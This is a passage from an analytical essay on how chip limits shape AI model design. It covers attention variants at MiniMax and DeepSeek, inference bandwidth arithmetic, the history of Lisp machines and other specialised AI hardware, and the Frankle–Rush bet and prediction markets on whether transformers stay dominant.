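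Sun's other reasons concern hardware and software. Many linear designs are limited by memory bandwidth even in training, so they leave much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused unless engineers heavily optimise how data moves to and from memory. They are also more sensitive to rounding, which makes it harder to store their memory in few bits. Engineers still needed good ways to reuse saved work when several requests begin with the same text, and to let the model check several guessed tokens at once. Sun thought all these problems could be solved.

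MiniMax published detailed results for a different hybrid, which combined full attention with sliding windows.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens (RULER) | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
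| Customer service for a telecoms company (τ²-Bench) | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Customer service for a shop (τ²-Bench) | 62.3 | 67.5 |

The first three rows are from pretraining, and the others are from models that MiniMax had trained further on example tasks. The losses are largest on long texts, where sliding windows also save the most. A developer who tested only short texts would have found a faster model with almost no loss in quality.

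These results are weaker evidence against hybrids than they look, because MiniMax made the sliding-window models by taking a model trained with full attention, changing some of its layers, and continuing to train it. Sun himself explains that a model learns early in training which of its parts to use for looking things up in distant text, and that later training can hardly change this. The hybrid may therefore have done badly because it started as a full-attention model.

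The blog post *Trouble in LA LA Land* (2025) objected to readers who took MiniMax's decision as proof that efficient attention had no future. Its writer's team was building hybrids, which gave the writer a stake in the question, but Sun's post supports the objection. Sun wrote that MiniMax was still working on efficient attention and expected its benefits to grow as texts became longer and GPUs improved more slowly.

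### Sparse attention

MiniMax changed its design again for its next model, M3, but chose sparse attention instead of returning to linear attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which keeps the full cache but reads only a small part of it for each token. A light scoring step first rates blocks of 128 tokens. Ordinary attention then covers only the 16 highest-rated blocks, or at most 2,048 tokens, however long the text.

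Lai and colleagues tested the method on a model with 109 billion weights that they trained from scratch on 3 trillion tokens. It did about as well as full attention on their benchmarks. At a million tokens, its attention took 28.4 times less arithmetic per token than full attention. On an H800, reading the input was 14.2 times as fast and writing new tokens was 7.6 times as fast, so the speedups were smaller than the saving in arithmetic.

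The choice of whole blocks is largely due to the hardware. If each query selected its own scattered tokens, the GPU would have few large matrix products to work on. Even with blocks, efficiency depends on the order of the work. A simple program takes one query at a time and fetches the blocks it needs. Its arithmetic intensity, measured in operations per byte, is roughly the number of queries that share one set of keys and values, which was 6 in M2. MiniMax's kernel instead takes one block at a time and gathers all the queries that selected it, which raises the intensity to about two-thirds of the block size, or 85.

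Lai and colleagues also say they kept ordinary attention as the basis so they could reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible. This is direct evidence of increasing returns to adoption. Years of work on attention kernels made sparse attention easier to introduce than linear attention, even though linear attention uses less memory on long texts.

DeepSeek chose a similar approach but also compressed the cache. In DeepSeek-V4, one kind of layer merges each small group of tokens into one cache entry and selects the most relevant entries. The other kind merges far more tokens into each entry and reads all the entries. In the smaller V4-Flash, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), 21 layers select 512 entries each and 20 layers read a cache compressed by a factor of 128. At a million tokens, each of those 20 layers reads about 7,800 entries.

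DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens, the larger V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs. For the first figure, DeepSeek counts a low-precision operation as less than a full one, so part of the saving in operations comes from lower precision rather than fewer operations.

In September 2026 DeepSeek shrank the cache further. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model in which several layers share one cache and store it in 4-bit numbers. The part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, about a seventy-ninth of what V3 needed, so a million tokens take up less than a gigabyte. The model also uses 16 billion weights for each token it writes but only 8 billion for each token it reads, because AI agents on long tasks read much more than they write.

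| Model | Attention design |
|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | Full attention in all 62 layers |
| Qwen3.5 | Three linear layers for each full-attention layer |
| Kimi Linear | Linear attention in most layers, full attention in the rest |
| Nemotron-H | Mamba-2 layers combined with attention layers |
| MiniMax-M3 | Sparse attention that reads 16 blocks of 128 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 layers that select 512 entries, 20 that read a cache compressed 128 times |
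| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Sparse attention in 38 of 40 layers, with a cache shared between layers |

DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash performs better overall than V4-Flash. This doesn't show that the smaller cache is harmless, because the new model also has nearly twice as many weights and DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion.

All the models in the table except MiniMax-M2 use less compute or memory for attention than a standard transformer, as one would expect when texts get longer and memory is scarce. Their developers did this in several ways, and none has yet displaced the others. Someone who knew the chips' limits could have predicted smaller caches much more easily than the choice between linear and sparse attention.

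### Reasoning models and memory bandwidth

Reasoning models are a hard test of the idea that hardware determines which methods succeed, because they write long chains of steps one token at a time, which uses a GPU very inefficiently.

Take the 72-billion-weight Qwen model on a server with eight H100s. In 16-bit numbers, its weights take up 144 gigabytes, and the eight chips together can read 26.8 trillion bytes per second. Its cache takes 328 kilobytes per token. If the user's text has reached 10,000 tokens, the chips must read another 3.3 gigabytes for each new token. The shortest possible time per token is

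(144 + 3.3) billion bytes ÷ 26.8 trillion bytes per second = 5.5 milliseconds

The server can therefore generate at most 182 tokens per second for this user. Multiplying by the weights takes about 0.02 milliseconds per token at full speed, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

When a model serves several people at once, the chips can use each read of the weights for all of them, but they have to read a separate cache for each person.

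| Users at once | Weights read (GB) | Caches read (GB) | Time per token (ms) | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 3 | 5.5 | 182 | 182 |
| 10 | 144 | 33 | 6.6 | 152 | 1,520 |
| 100 | 144 | 328 | 17.6 | 57 | 5,680 |
| 100, with a cache as small as DeepSeek-V3's | 144 | 70 | 8.0 | 125 | 12,510 |

With 100 users, the server produces 31 times as many tokens as with one, but each user waits three times as long. Most of the delay then comes from reading the caches. The last row is hypothetical because it gives the Qwen model another design's cache, but it shows why developers of reasoning models put so much work into compression. These are upper limits, because no real server uses its full memory bandwidth or communicates between chips instantly.

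In a mixture-of-experts model, the links between chips can limit speed more than memory does. Zhao and colleagues consider a system in which each chip holds one expert and processes about 32 tokens at a time. Over links of 50 gigabytes per second, sending the tokens to their experts and collecting the results takes 121 microseconds per layer. To keep the links busy, the system alternates between two batches, which doubles the time per layer. With 61 layers, each token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, so a user gets no more than 67 tokens per second even if the arithmetic takes no time. On a newer NVIDIA system that joins 72 GPUs with links of 900 gigabytes per second, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200 tokens per second.

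DeepSeek also made some of the serial work parallel. A small extra module in V3 predicts one token further ahead, and the main model checks that prediction together with its next step. The predictions are right 80 to 90% of the time, so V3 generates text 1.8 times as fast.

Slow generation affects training as well as use. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning model must generate many answers before it can learn from them. Thousands of answers at once make a good batch, but they differ in length. DeepSeek notes that generation often ends with small batches, when most answers are finished and a few long ones remain.

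Developers adopted long generation despite all this because it made models better. Zhao and colleagues credit it with significant gains in mathematics, programming and general reasoning, first in OpenAI's o1 and o3 and then in models such as DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, which uses 13 billion weights per token, performs comparably on reasoning tasks to V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion, when Flash is allowed to write longer chains of reasoning. These are developers' own accounts, and they don't show how much of the field's progress came from longer chains and how much from better data or larger models.

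The first reasoning models ran on transformers whose attention required more computation with each step they generated. Developers changed the architecture afterwards, and DeepSeek cites the computational demands of long reasoning as one of its main reasons for redesigning attention in V4. So hardware fit did not make reasoning a driver of progress, but it influenced what engineers worked on once reasoning models had appeared.

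Language models that generate long answers still suited the hardware better than recurrent networks would have, because their pretraining remained parallel. Long generation might have spread more slowly without batching, because each user would have needed a separate chip. Demand for faster answers has also encouraged companies to build chips specifically for running models.

### Deriving a design from the limits of a chip

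If fit with hardware shapes the details of a model, developers should be able to calculate good ones from a chip's specifications. Luoyang Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs*, tried this for the NVIDIA Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. They assumed one user, an input of 1,024 tokens and an output of 16.

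The researchers evaluated 1,942 transformer designs that varied in depth, width, number of experts, cache size and the size of the fully connected stages. Training them all would have been too expensive, so they trained 170 on 10 billion tokens each and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its dimensions. The formula explained about 95% of the variation in loss among models left out of the fit, although the paper gives inconsistent figures for how many were left out. They used the roofline rule to estimate how long each design would take to run on the chip. A design ranked among the best if no other was both faster and more accurate.

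All of these were mixture-of-experts models. When a chip generates text for one user, it spends most of its time reading weights, and it reads only the weights of the experts it uses. Adding experts improves the model without slowing it down, as long as they fit in memory. The best designs used just one expert per token, because using more would mean reading more weights.

The best designs were also wide and shallow, generally with fewer than 20 layers. Those meant to write quickly had many experts, while those meant to read the input quickly had few, because a short input's tokens spread over many experts and the chip has to load them all to process only a few tokens each. About 8 experts worked best for a balance between reading and writing.

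To check the method, Sun and colleagues chose a design that ran as fast on the Jetson as the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, and trained both designs on the same data. The new design reached a perplexity of 50.9, 19% lower than the 63.1 for Qwen's. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. However, Qwen's developers had not designed their model for the Jetson. Both scores are also poor by the standards of fully trained models, so the ranking could change with more training.

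The study suggests that mixture-of-experts models suit different kinds of machine, since they did best on the Jetson, a small computer, with one user, and developers also choose them for huge clusters. But DeepSeek-V3 and MiniMax-M2 have about 60 layers and send each token to 8 experts or more, while the best designs for the Jetson had a third as many layers and sent each token to one expert. Sun and colleagues conclude that the best design for one platform does not carry over to another.

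A forecaster could use this method to predict the shape of the next transformer for a known chip. It would not help predict a new paradigm, because the search covered only transformers and the formula for loss came from training them. It also couldn't have predicted reasoning models, because output length was an assumption.

### Separating fit from quality and habit

Developers design a model for many different reasons, and outsiders rarely see the alternatives. MiniMax is unusual because it explained why it changed its mind and chose full attention for M2. The rivals to full attention did poorly on hard tasks, used the GPU poorly and lacked software. They lacked software because engineers had earlier chosen to spend years on full attention and much less time on its rivals.

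The way companies test ideas also favours familiar designs. Zhao and colleagues describe trying each technique on small models, then tuning it a little at large scale before including it in the one full training run. This is sensible because a full run is so expensive, but a method that needs new kernels, or only shows its advantage in large models, will often fail the first test. MiniMax had the opposite problem when its linear hybrid passed the small tests but showed its weakness later.

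Developers still change the details of their designs rather than keeping them out of habit. MiniMax moved from linear-attention hybrids to full attention and then to sparse attention over successive model generations, and DeepSeek dropped its limit on how many machines each token could be sent to. Both companies have kept some form of attention and a design made mostly of matrix multiplications.

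Developers also try to change the hardware. DeepSeek stores the expert weights of V4 in 4-bit numbers, which saves memory now but doesn't make the multiplication faster on existing chips. DeepSeek says future chips could make the multiplication a third more efficient. Its other requests to chip makers include enough power to run arithmetic, memory and network at full load together. If chip makers agree, V4's successors will suit the next chips well partly because DeepSeek helped to specify them. A forecaster who saw only the finished chips could think they had led to DeepSeek's design choices, when those choices had helped to shape the chips.

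## Hardware built for one method, from Lisp machines to transformer chips

Chips that developers such as DeepSeek helped to specify could keep a method in the lead after a better one has appeared. In the 1980s, companies and governments spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computers for one kind of AI, which provides some evidence of how well specialized hardware can keep a method ahead.

### Lisp machines

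Lisp, the main language of American AI research at the time, stores nearly everything as lists. Each link in a list holds two memory addresses, one for an item and one for the rest of the list. The PDP-10, a computer used in many AI laboratories, packed both addresses into a 36-bit word. Each address therefore had 18 bits, enough to refer to about 262,000 words of memory, but large programs needed more.

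Lisp also lets a variable hold a number at one moment and a list at the next, so a program has to check what type of value it has before adding. On an ordinary processor these checks took extra instructions, which could make an addition take five times as long. In the 1970s engineers at MIT's AI Laboratory built a computer that labeled every value with its type and checked the labels while it did the addition. Programs were also smaller on this machine. *Symbolics, Inc*, a paper by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues on the best-known Lisp machine company, gives the example of a short program that took 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on the MIT machine.

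Symbolics, which former members of the laboratory helped to found in 1980, did well at first. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that its revenue had risen 73% in six months, to $51.6 million, and that it employed 880 people. Its product sales then fell from $101.6 million in 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988. By 1988 customers had installed only about 7,000 Lisp machines of any make. A Symbolics computer cost between $36,000 and $125,000, while Sun Microsystems sold general-purpose workstations from $14,000 that ran Lisp well enough.

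Graylin and colleagues mostly blame Symbolics's management. The company had no agreed goal, built even its own monitors, and would not sell its software without its hardware. But Sun's workstations also drove the other Lisp machine makers out of the market, so one company's mistakes can't be the main reason. Co-founder Dan Weinreb, in *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, accepts much of the criticism but puts more weight on changes outside the company. Programmers found ways to run Lisp efficiently on ordinary processors. Workstations shared a growing stock of Unix software that Symbolics machines could not run. Intel, Motorola and IBM also kept making processors faster and cheaper, at a rate a small company could hardly match.

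The formula for how long researchers would have waited without GPUs can also estimate how long a specialised machine stays ahead. If the machine is S times as fast as an ordinary one and costs R times as much, and ordinary processors double in speed every T years, then

years ahead = T × log₂(S / R)

Hooker gives a thousandfold improvement in microprocessors between 1980 and 2010, or a doubling about every three years. At that rate, a fivefold gain in speed would have kept Symbolics ahead of Sun in speed for the price for just under three years, since its cheapest machine cost 2.6 times as much as Sun's. The real lead was probably shorter, because the fivefold gain applied only to certain operations. Symbolics also shipped one line of machines about a year late and the next about two years late, delays that would have used up most of the lead.

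Symbolic AI did not depend on these machines. Some expert systems, programs that apply rules written by specialists, were profitable. Weinreb cites one that helped American Express detect fraud. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) puts its yearly return at 45 to 67%. After 1988 such programs could run on cheap processors that improved every year. Symbolic AI still lost its lead, so lack of suitable hardware is a poor explanation for its decline. Weinreb thinks customers turned against the whole field because academics and companies had promised too much.

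### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build parallel computers for logic programming, in which a program is a set of facts and rules, and running it means proving a statement from them. The planners wanted 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second, where an inference is roughly one application of a rule. A typical workstation at the time managed about 100,000.

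The difficulty was partly in the method. Suppose a person may enter a building if they have a ticket or work there. An ordinary logic program tries the first rule and, if it fails, goes back and tries the second. Going back is awkward when many processors are working at once, so the project's languages made each processor commit to one rule and discard the rest. A program could then miss a proof that existed. By changing the method to suit parallel hardware, the designers gave up part of what made logic programming attractive.

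The project produced five working parallel machines, but ordinary workstations soon outperformed much of its hardware. It cost a little under ¥57 billion, or about $320 million. A New York Times report, reproduced on a San José State University page, puts the cost at $400 million and says that Japan's computer industry did not want the resulting technology. Both figures are small compared with the roughly $1.5 billion that IBM spent on research and development in 1982 alone.

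### The Connection Machine

Danny Hillis designed the Connection Machine at MIT, and his company, Thinking Machines, began selling it in 1986. The first model had up to 65,536 simple processors, each working on one bit at a time. Hooker lists it among machines designed for logic programming and says these machines suited neural networks poorly.

This is only partly right. Hillis did have symbolic AI in mind, including searches through large networks of linked facts, and users could program the machine in a version of Lisp. But Lisp is a general-purpose language, and in 1987 Guy Blelloch and Charles Rosenberg used a Connection Machine to train NETtalk, a neural network that learned to pronounce English text. They reported nearly twice the speed of a Cray-2, one of the fastest supercomputers of the time. Communication between the processors limited the speed more than arithmetic did.

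Arithmetic was a weakness too. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers one bit at a time takes about 32 × 32 = 1,024 steps, so 65,536 processors complete only about 64 multiplications per step. The second model, from 1987, offered separate chips for arithmetic and reached 2.5 billion operations per second. Thinking Machines sold at least 70 Connection Machines. Its last design, from 1991, used the same family of processors as Sun's workstations. The company went bankrupt after DARPA, the US military's research agency, stopped paying for its machines.

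Another computer on Hooker's list, the Ring Array Processor of 1989, does not belong there, because its designers at Berkeley built it to train neural networks. Hooker also mentions two neural-network chips from the 1990s that soon disappeared because each new version cost too much to make. Purpose-built hardware failed in this period even when it served the method that later won, so its failure is better evidence about the economics of small markets than about the quality of symbolic AI.

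### How chips followed neural networks

The specialised chips that succeeded came after deep learning had paying users. Tselepi and colleagues compare the histories of image-generating models and chips, and conclude that hardware changed in response to models rather than guiding them. The dates of some of the main changes support this.

| Method | Breakthrough | Hardware that followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
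| Deep convolutional networks | 2012 | Google's first TPU, 2015 | 3 years |
| Deep convolutional networks | 2012 | Tensor Cores in NVIDIA's Volta chips, 2017 | 5 years |
| Transformers | 2017 | Circuits and number formats for transformers in NVIDIA's Hopper chips, 2022 | 5 years |

Tselepi and colleagues go too far when they say that model designers rarely took hardware into account. Vaswani's team justified the transformer partly by its parallelism, and DeepSeek fitted its models to the speed of particular hardware links. The claim may be true of image generators.

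Google's first TPU only ran trained networks, for tasks such as ranking search results and translation. It had 65,536 multipliers in a 256 by 256 grid, the same number as the Connection Machine had processors. The Connection Machine could send data between any two processors, whereas each cell in the TPU's grid could pass numbers only to its neighbours. This design removed the communication problem that Blelloch and Rosenberg found, but only for calculations whose data moves in a fixed pattern.

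This design wastes capacity when a calculation doesn't fill the grid. Most later TPUs have a 128-by-128 grid, or 16,384 cells. One of the 4-by-4 matrices in a capsule network occupies 16 of them, about 0.1%. Mamba's update, written as a matrix product, does useful work only in the 128 cells along the diagonal, or 0.8%. A TPU can do such work on its other circuits, but those are much slower than the full grid.

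Number formats became specialised in the same way. Computer Architecture Today attributes much of the recent gain in speed to the discovery that neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic. The area of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of significant binary digits. A standard 32-bit number has 24 of these, while bfloat16, a 16-bit format that Google introduced for neural networks, has 8. Since 24² is 576 and 8² is 64, about nine bfloat16 multipliers fit in the space of one 32-bit multiplier.

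A neural network can work with low-precision numbers because small errors in millions of weights tend to cancel out, but other programs may fail. In bfloat16, the next number after 256 is 258, so a program that counts by adding 1 gets stuck at 256. Someone whose method needs exact values has to use the chip's higher-precision circuits and gets much less speed for the same money.

### Planning a chip years ahead

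A company in a hurry can produce a new chip faster than the two to three years Hooker estimates. Google's engineers put their first TPU into service about 15 months after they began. Her cost estimate of $30 million to $80 million dates from 2019, and a design for the newest manufacturing processes can cost several hundred million. Even at $80 million, the design cost comes to over $11,000 per chip if 7,000 are sold, which is the number of Lisp machines in use in 1988, and $80 per chip if a million are sold.

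A chip also has to stay useful for about three years after it goes on sale. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that a new method displaces the one the chip serves. The chance that the old method still leads after two and a half years of design is 0.9^2.5, or 77%, and the chance that it still leads three years later is 0.9^5.5, or 56%. If the chip fixes only matrix multiplication in its circuits, and there is a 2% chance each year that this operation becomes unimportant, the 56% rises to 89%.

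This is why chip designers prefer to build into hardware the parts of a calculation that change least. Computer Architecture Today describes the same policy at YouTube, whose video chip has dedicated circuits only for work that takes a lot of computation and rarely changes. Matrix multiplication has lasted through convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers, but particular kinds of attention have been much less stable. MiniMax went from linear attention to full attention and then to sparse attention in less time than most companies need to design a chip.

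### Transformer-only chips and separate chips for each job

Etched, an American start-up, made a bigger bet in 2024 when it announced Sohu, a chip that can run only transformers. It argued that much of a GPU's area goes to flexibility that a company serving a transformer never uses. Sohu could not run recurrent or state-space models, and hybrids that mix Mamba-2 layers with attention would also be a problem. Etched's success depends on developers continuing to use fairly standard transformers.

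Taalas, a Canadian start-up, makes chips with the weights of a single model built into their circuits. In February 2026 it presented a chip for the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and claimed about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user. An H100 must read the model's 16 billion bytes of 16-bit weights from memory for each token, which limits it to about 210 tokens per second for one user. The Taalas chip is faster partly because it stores the weights in fewer bits, but mostly because it doesn't have to fetch them from separate memory.

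Llama 3.1 was already a year and a half old by then. Taalas says it can adapt its design to a new model in about two months because only a few layers of the chip have to change. If so, a buyer would be committed to one model for a year or so, though Taalas's business would still depend on later models resembling present ones.

Other companies specialise their chips by job instead of by method. Arithmetic limits how fast a model reads a long prompt, so expensive fast memory helps little. When the model writes an answer for one user, the limit is memory. Training needs a lot of arithmetic and memory, as well as fast links between chips. In September 2025 NVIDIA announced the Rubin CPX, a chip for long prompts that uses cheaper graphics-card memory. Amazon has sold separate chips for training and for running models for several years.

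The usual way to speed up generation is to put more memory on the chip itself. Tselepi and colleagues describe both a Groq design for quick responses and the Cerebras CS-1, a wafer-sized processor with 18 gigabytes of on-chip memory. The 72-billion-weight Qwen model takes up 144 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, so its weights alone would fill eight of these wafers.

Chips for generation tie the field to transformers much less than Sohu does. A recurrent network also has to read all its weights for every token it writes, so faster memory would help it as much as a transformer. It might benefit more on long answers, because its state doesn't grow with the text. But ordinary recurrent networks would still be slow to train.

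### The effect on everything else

For most of computing history, nearly everyone used the same kind of general-purpose processor. Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, argue that this arrangement sustained itself because buyers paid for better processors, which attracted more buyers. The cycle can reverse once general-purpose processors improve slowly, because some users then gain more by moving to specialised chips. When they leave, the general market has less money for improvements, so it slows further and others have a reason to leave too.

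Suppose a new general-purpose processor costs $1 billion to design and sells 10 million units, so each buyer contributes $100. If 40% of buyers switch to specialized chips, the rest have to pay $167 each or accept a cheaper design. The people who can't switch include those whose programs have too few users to justify a specialized chip, and those whose calculations wouldn't run much faster on one.

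In machine learning, this would make a method that needs ordinary processors less attractive each year, even if the method itself didn't change. If accelerators improved by 40% a year and CPUs by 10%, accelerators would gain an elevenfold advantage in ten years. This is another kind of increasing returns, because the popular method benefits from its own chips and its rivals also lose support for theirs.

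But specialisation is not the main reason CPUs slowed down. Power limits were already holding back their clock speeds in 2009, before deep learning had created much demand for other chips. Thompson and Spanuth also argue that the slowdown made specialisation worthwhile. Many users who left CPUs moved to GPUs, which thousands of other programs also use, so they joined another large market and did not have to pay for custom chips.

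### Chips for methods that did not take over

Neuromorphic chips, which imitate how nerve cells communicate, come closer to a test of whether hardware can promote a method. They run spiking neural networks, in which each unit adds up incoming pulses until the total passes a threshold, then sends its own pulse and starts again. Units that receive no pulses do almost no work, which saves energy. GPUs can't take much advantage of this because the silent units are scattered.

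IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, had a million spiking neurons. Tselepi and colleagues report that it used 63 milliwatts to detect and classify objects in video at 30 frames per second, or about 2 millijoules per frame. Intel followed in 2017 with Loihi, which could also learn on the chip. It later combined 1,152 Loihi 2 chips into Hala Point, which has 1.15 billion neurons. Spiking networks have remained a small research field.

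One reason is that spiking networks are hard to train. Backpropagation depends on how a small change in a weight would change the output. In the example above, raising the first pulse from 4 to 4.1 changes nothing, because the unit fires either way. The slope is therefore zero almost everywhere. Researchers work around this by treating the threshold as gradual during training, but they have not shown that spiking networks learn as well as ordinary ones at large scale. Neuromorphic hardware removed an important drawback of spiking networks but did not make them easier to train.

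The contest was unfair, though, because Intel and IBM made these chips in small numbers, mainly for research, and few people knew how to program them, while anyone with a gaming card could work on ordinary networks. If thousands of students had owned a Loihi, they might have found a better way to train spiking networks.

Graphcore, a British company, had more money and aimed at ordinary machine learning. Its second-generation processor had 1,472 cores, each with its own memory and able to run a different program. This suited sparse networks, graph networks and small batches, all of which GPUs handle badly. The chip held about 900 megabytes of memory, enough for 450 million 16-bit weights. That was ample for many models when Graphcore started in 2016, but within a few years the leading language models had hundreds of times as many weights, and nearly all their work was in large matrix products.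 Graphcore's guess about which methods would matter had been reasonable but wrong. The company struggled to find customers, and the Japanese company SoftBank bought it in 2024.

### Whether the old failures are still a guide

In all these cases, specialised hardware either followed a method that was already winning or failed to make its own method win. The failures are weaker evidence than they seem that hardware can't make a method win. Investors rarely pay for mass production of a chip until its method has customers, so a losing method almost never gets good, cheap hardware with mature software. Nobody has backed a losing method on the scale at which companies now back the transformer. A method can also fail to benefit from special hardware and still win 20 years later, as neural networks did after the early machines built for them.

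GPUs are unlikely to lose the way Lisp machines did. In the 1980s a specialised machine had to compete with ordinary processors that sold in far larger numbers and improved quickly. Now accelerators have the larger budget. NVIDIA reported about $115 billion in data-centre revenue for the year to January 2025, over a thousand times Symbolics's product sales in 1986, or about 400 times after inflation. CPUs also no longer improve fast enough to overtake a GPU at matrix multiplication in a few years.

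The old failures are a better guide to what may happen to more specialised rivals of the GPU. Like Symbolics, a company that sells transformer-only chips offers higher speed on one kind of program and competes with a mass-market product that runs that program fairly well, along with many others. By the formula used for Lisp machines, a chip that gives ten times the speed for the same money stays ahead for 6.6 years if GPUs double in value for money every two years. A better attention method that runs on GPUs but not on the chip could end the lead much sooner.

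GPUs succeeded partly because NVIDIA kept making them easier to program. Computer Architecture Today points out that GPUs had become general enough for scientific computing before deep learning needed them. The same flexibility makes them less likely to lock the field into one method. Developers have moved between full, linear and sparse attention on the same GPUs, though they had to write new kernels. They would give up much more by moving to a method without large matrix products, because it couldn't use most of the chip's speed.

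Today's accelerators, like the older machines, depend on a few buyers. Symbolics and Thinking Machines suffered when DARPA cut its spending, and a handful of technology companies now account for much of the demand for AI chips. If those companies lost confidence in large models, chip makers would have less reason to design for such models, but existing chips would remain available, probably at much lower prices. Researchers with small budgets could then afford more computation, and the cheapest experiments would still be those built from large matrix multiplications.

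## Forecasts of the next dominant method and how hardware trends would have scored

If experiments built from large matrix products are the cheapest to run, the transformer should be hard to displace. Machine learning researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush have a bet on whether it will be displaced, which comes due on 1 January 2027.

### The Frankle–Rush wager

The proposition is that on that day a "Transformer-like" model will still lead on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Frankle took "Yes" and Rush took "No". In *Podcast episode* (2022), an interview with the linguist Chris Potts, Rush said that S4, the early state-space model, had done well on several tasks. He had also noticed that transformer code from 2017 still looked much like current code, and he wanted to bet that a small laboratory could develop something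 very different.

Rush nevertheless expected to lose, for reasons that had little to do with the designs' merits. He thought developers would avoid major changes because they plan very large training runs years ahead. He also expected chip makers to build in support for the transformer because it works, which would make other designs harder to explore. He was describing increasing returns, much as in Arthur's model.

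Potts replied that cheaper training would help Rush, because more people could afford to try other designs. Small experiments do get cheaper, but the largest training runs have become more expensive. When Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, introduced its hardware database, it reported that leading chips become 30% more cost-effective each year while training compute grows four- to fivefold. At those rates, the cost of the largest runs grows three- to nearly fourfold each year.

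The public can forecast the result on two websites. In May 2024, the users will_aldred and elifland posted a version of the bet, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), on Metaculus, which combines forecasters' probabilities. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the market *Is attention all you need?* follows the wager directly. Each site also has a similar question with an earlier deadline: Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) and Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* (SOTA means state of the art).

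| Chance that transformers still lead | Late 2024 | Early 2025 | August 2025 | Latest copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 1 January 2027 | 72% | 90% | 92% | 98% (late 2025) |
| Metaculus, December 2025 | 85% | 87% | 90% | 94% (November 2025) |
| Manifold, 1 January 2027 | – | – | 56% | 64% (April 2026) |
| Manifold, start of 2026 | 68% | – | – | 97% (December 2025) |

Few people took part in some of these. The 72% came from 13 forecasters and the 98% from 19.

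Part of the rise on Metaculus is due to the approaching deadline. If a successor were equally likely to arrive in any year, 72% with 2.2 years to go would imply a yearly chance of about 14%. With 14 months to go, the same yearly chance would give 84%. The forecasters' 98% implies a yearly chance of less than 2%, so they had either become more confident in transformers or adopted a broader definition of a transformer.

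Manifold's 64% is harder to explain. With less than nine months left, it implies a yearly chance of nearly 50% that something else takes over. But in the same month, Manifold's very small market *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* stood at only 15%. Some traders are probably betting on how the judges will classify the winner rather than on which model will win.

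### What counts as a transformer

According to a Manifold trader, Rush said that a mixture-of-experts model counts as long as its experts are transformers. Another trader asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which alternates attention with Mamba layers, and got no ruling. Whether hybrids count matters because the field is already in a hybrid era, according to *Not All Attention Is Equal*, a survey from August 2026. Qwen3.5, for example, is a hybrid.

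Markets with other deadlines use different rules, so the same hybrid could count as a transformer in one and as a new architecture in another. In Manifold's market on the start of 2026, a modified but recognisable transformer still counts as a transformer, and a successor has to differ from transformers as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks. Ties go to the transformer. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, which stood at 27% in April 2026, accepts a "significant fusion" of a transformer with other components as new.

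Suppose an ordinary transformer has a 50% chance of leading, a hybrid 45%, and anything else 5%. "Yes" then has a 95% chance of winning if hybrids count and a 50% chance if they don't. If the judges are equally likely to rule either way, the chance is 72.5%. Two people who agree about the technology could therefore differ by 45 points on the bet because they expect different rulings on hybrids.

Judges also have to know what is inside the leading models, but the developers disclose little. The proposition doesn't list the benchmarks either. Rush was unsure how to judge diffusion models that consist mostly of attention, and said he would have to ask Frankle.

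### Moravec's forecast from computing power

Metaculus and Manifold ask about a particular design. The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, asked only when machines would be fast enough. He measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and estimated the brain's needs from the eye's:

- A human retina detects edges or motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
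- A computer vision program of the time needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina took 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS.

As a check, he noted that the chess computer Deep Blue, which had just beaten Garry Kasparov, performed the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS when playing chess, a thirtieth of the estimate for the whole brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov used his brain for chess at about one-thirtieth efficiency.

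By Moravec's figures, AI programs in 1998 ran at about 500 MIPS. Speed would have to double 17.6 times to reach 100 million MIPS. If it doubled every year, as in the late 1990s, it would reach that level in about 2015, compared with 2024 if it doubled every 18 months and 2033 if it doubled every two years. Moravec predicted that machines costing about $1,000 would reach it in the 2020s.

Moravec's forecast did well if judged on speed alone. The V100, released in 2017, does 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 125 million MIPS if each one counts as an instruction, though it cost many times the $1,000 he forecast. It reaches that speed only when multiplying matrices. Moravec would have recognised this limitation, because he rated Deep Blue at only 1,000 MIPS for general work.

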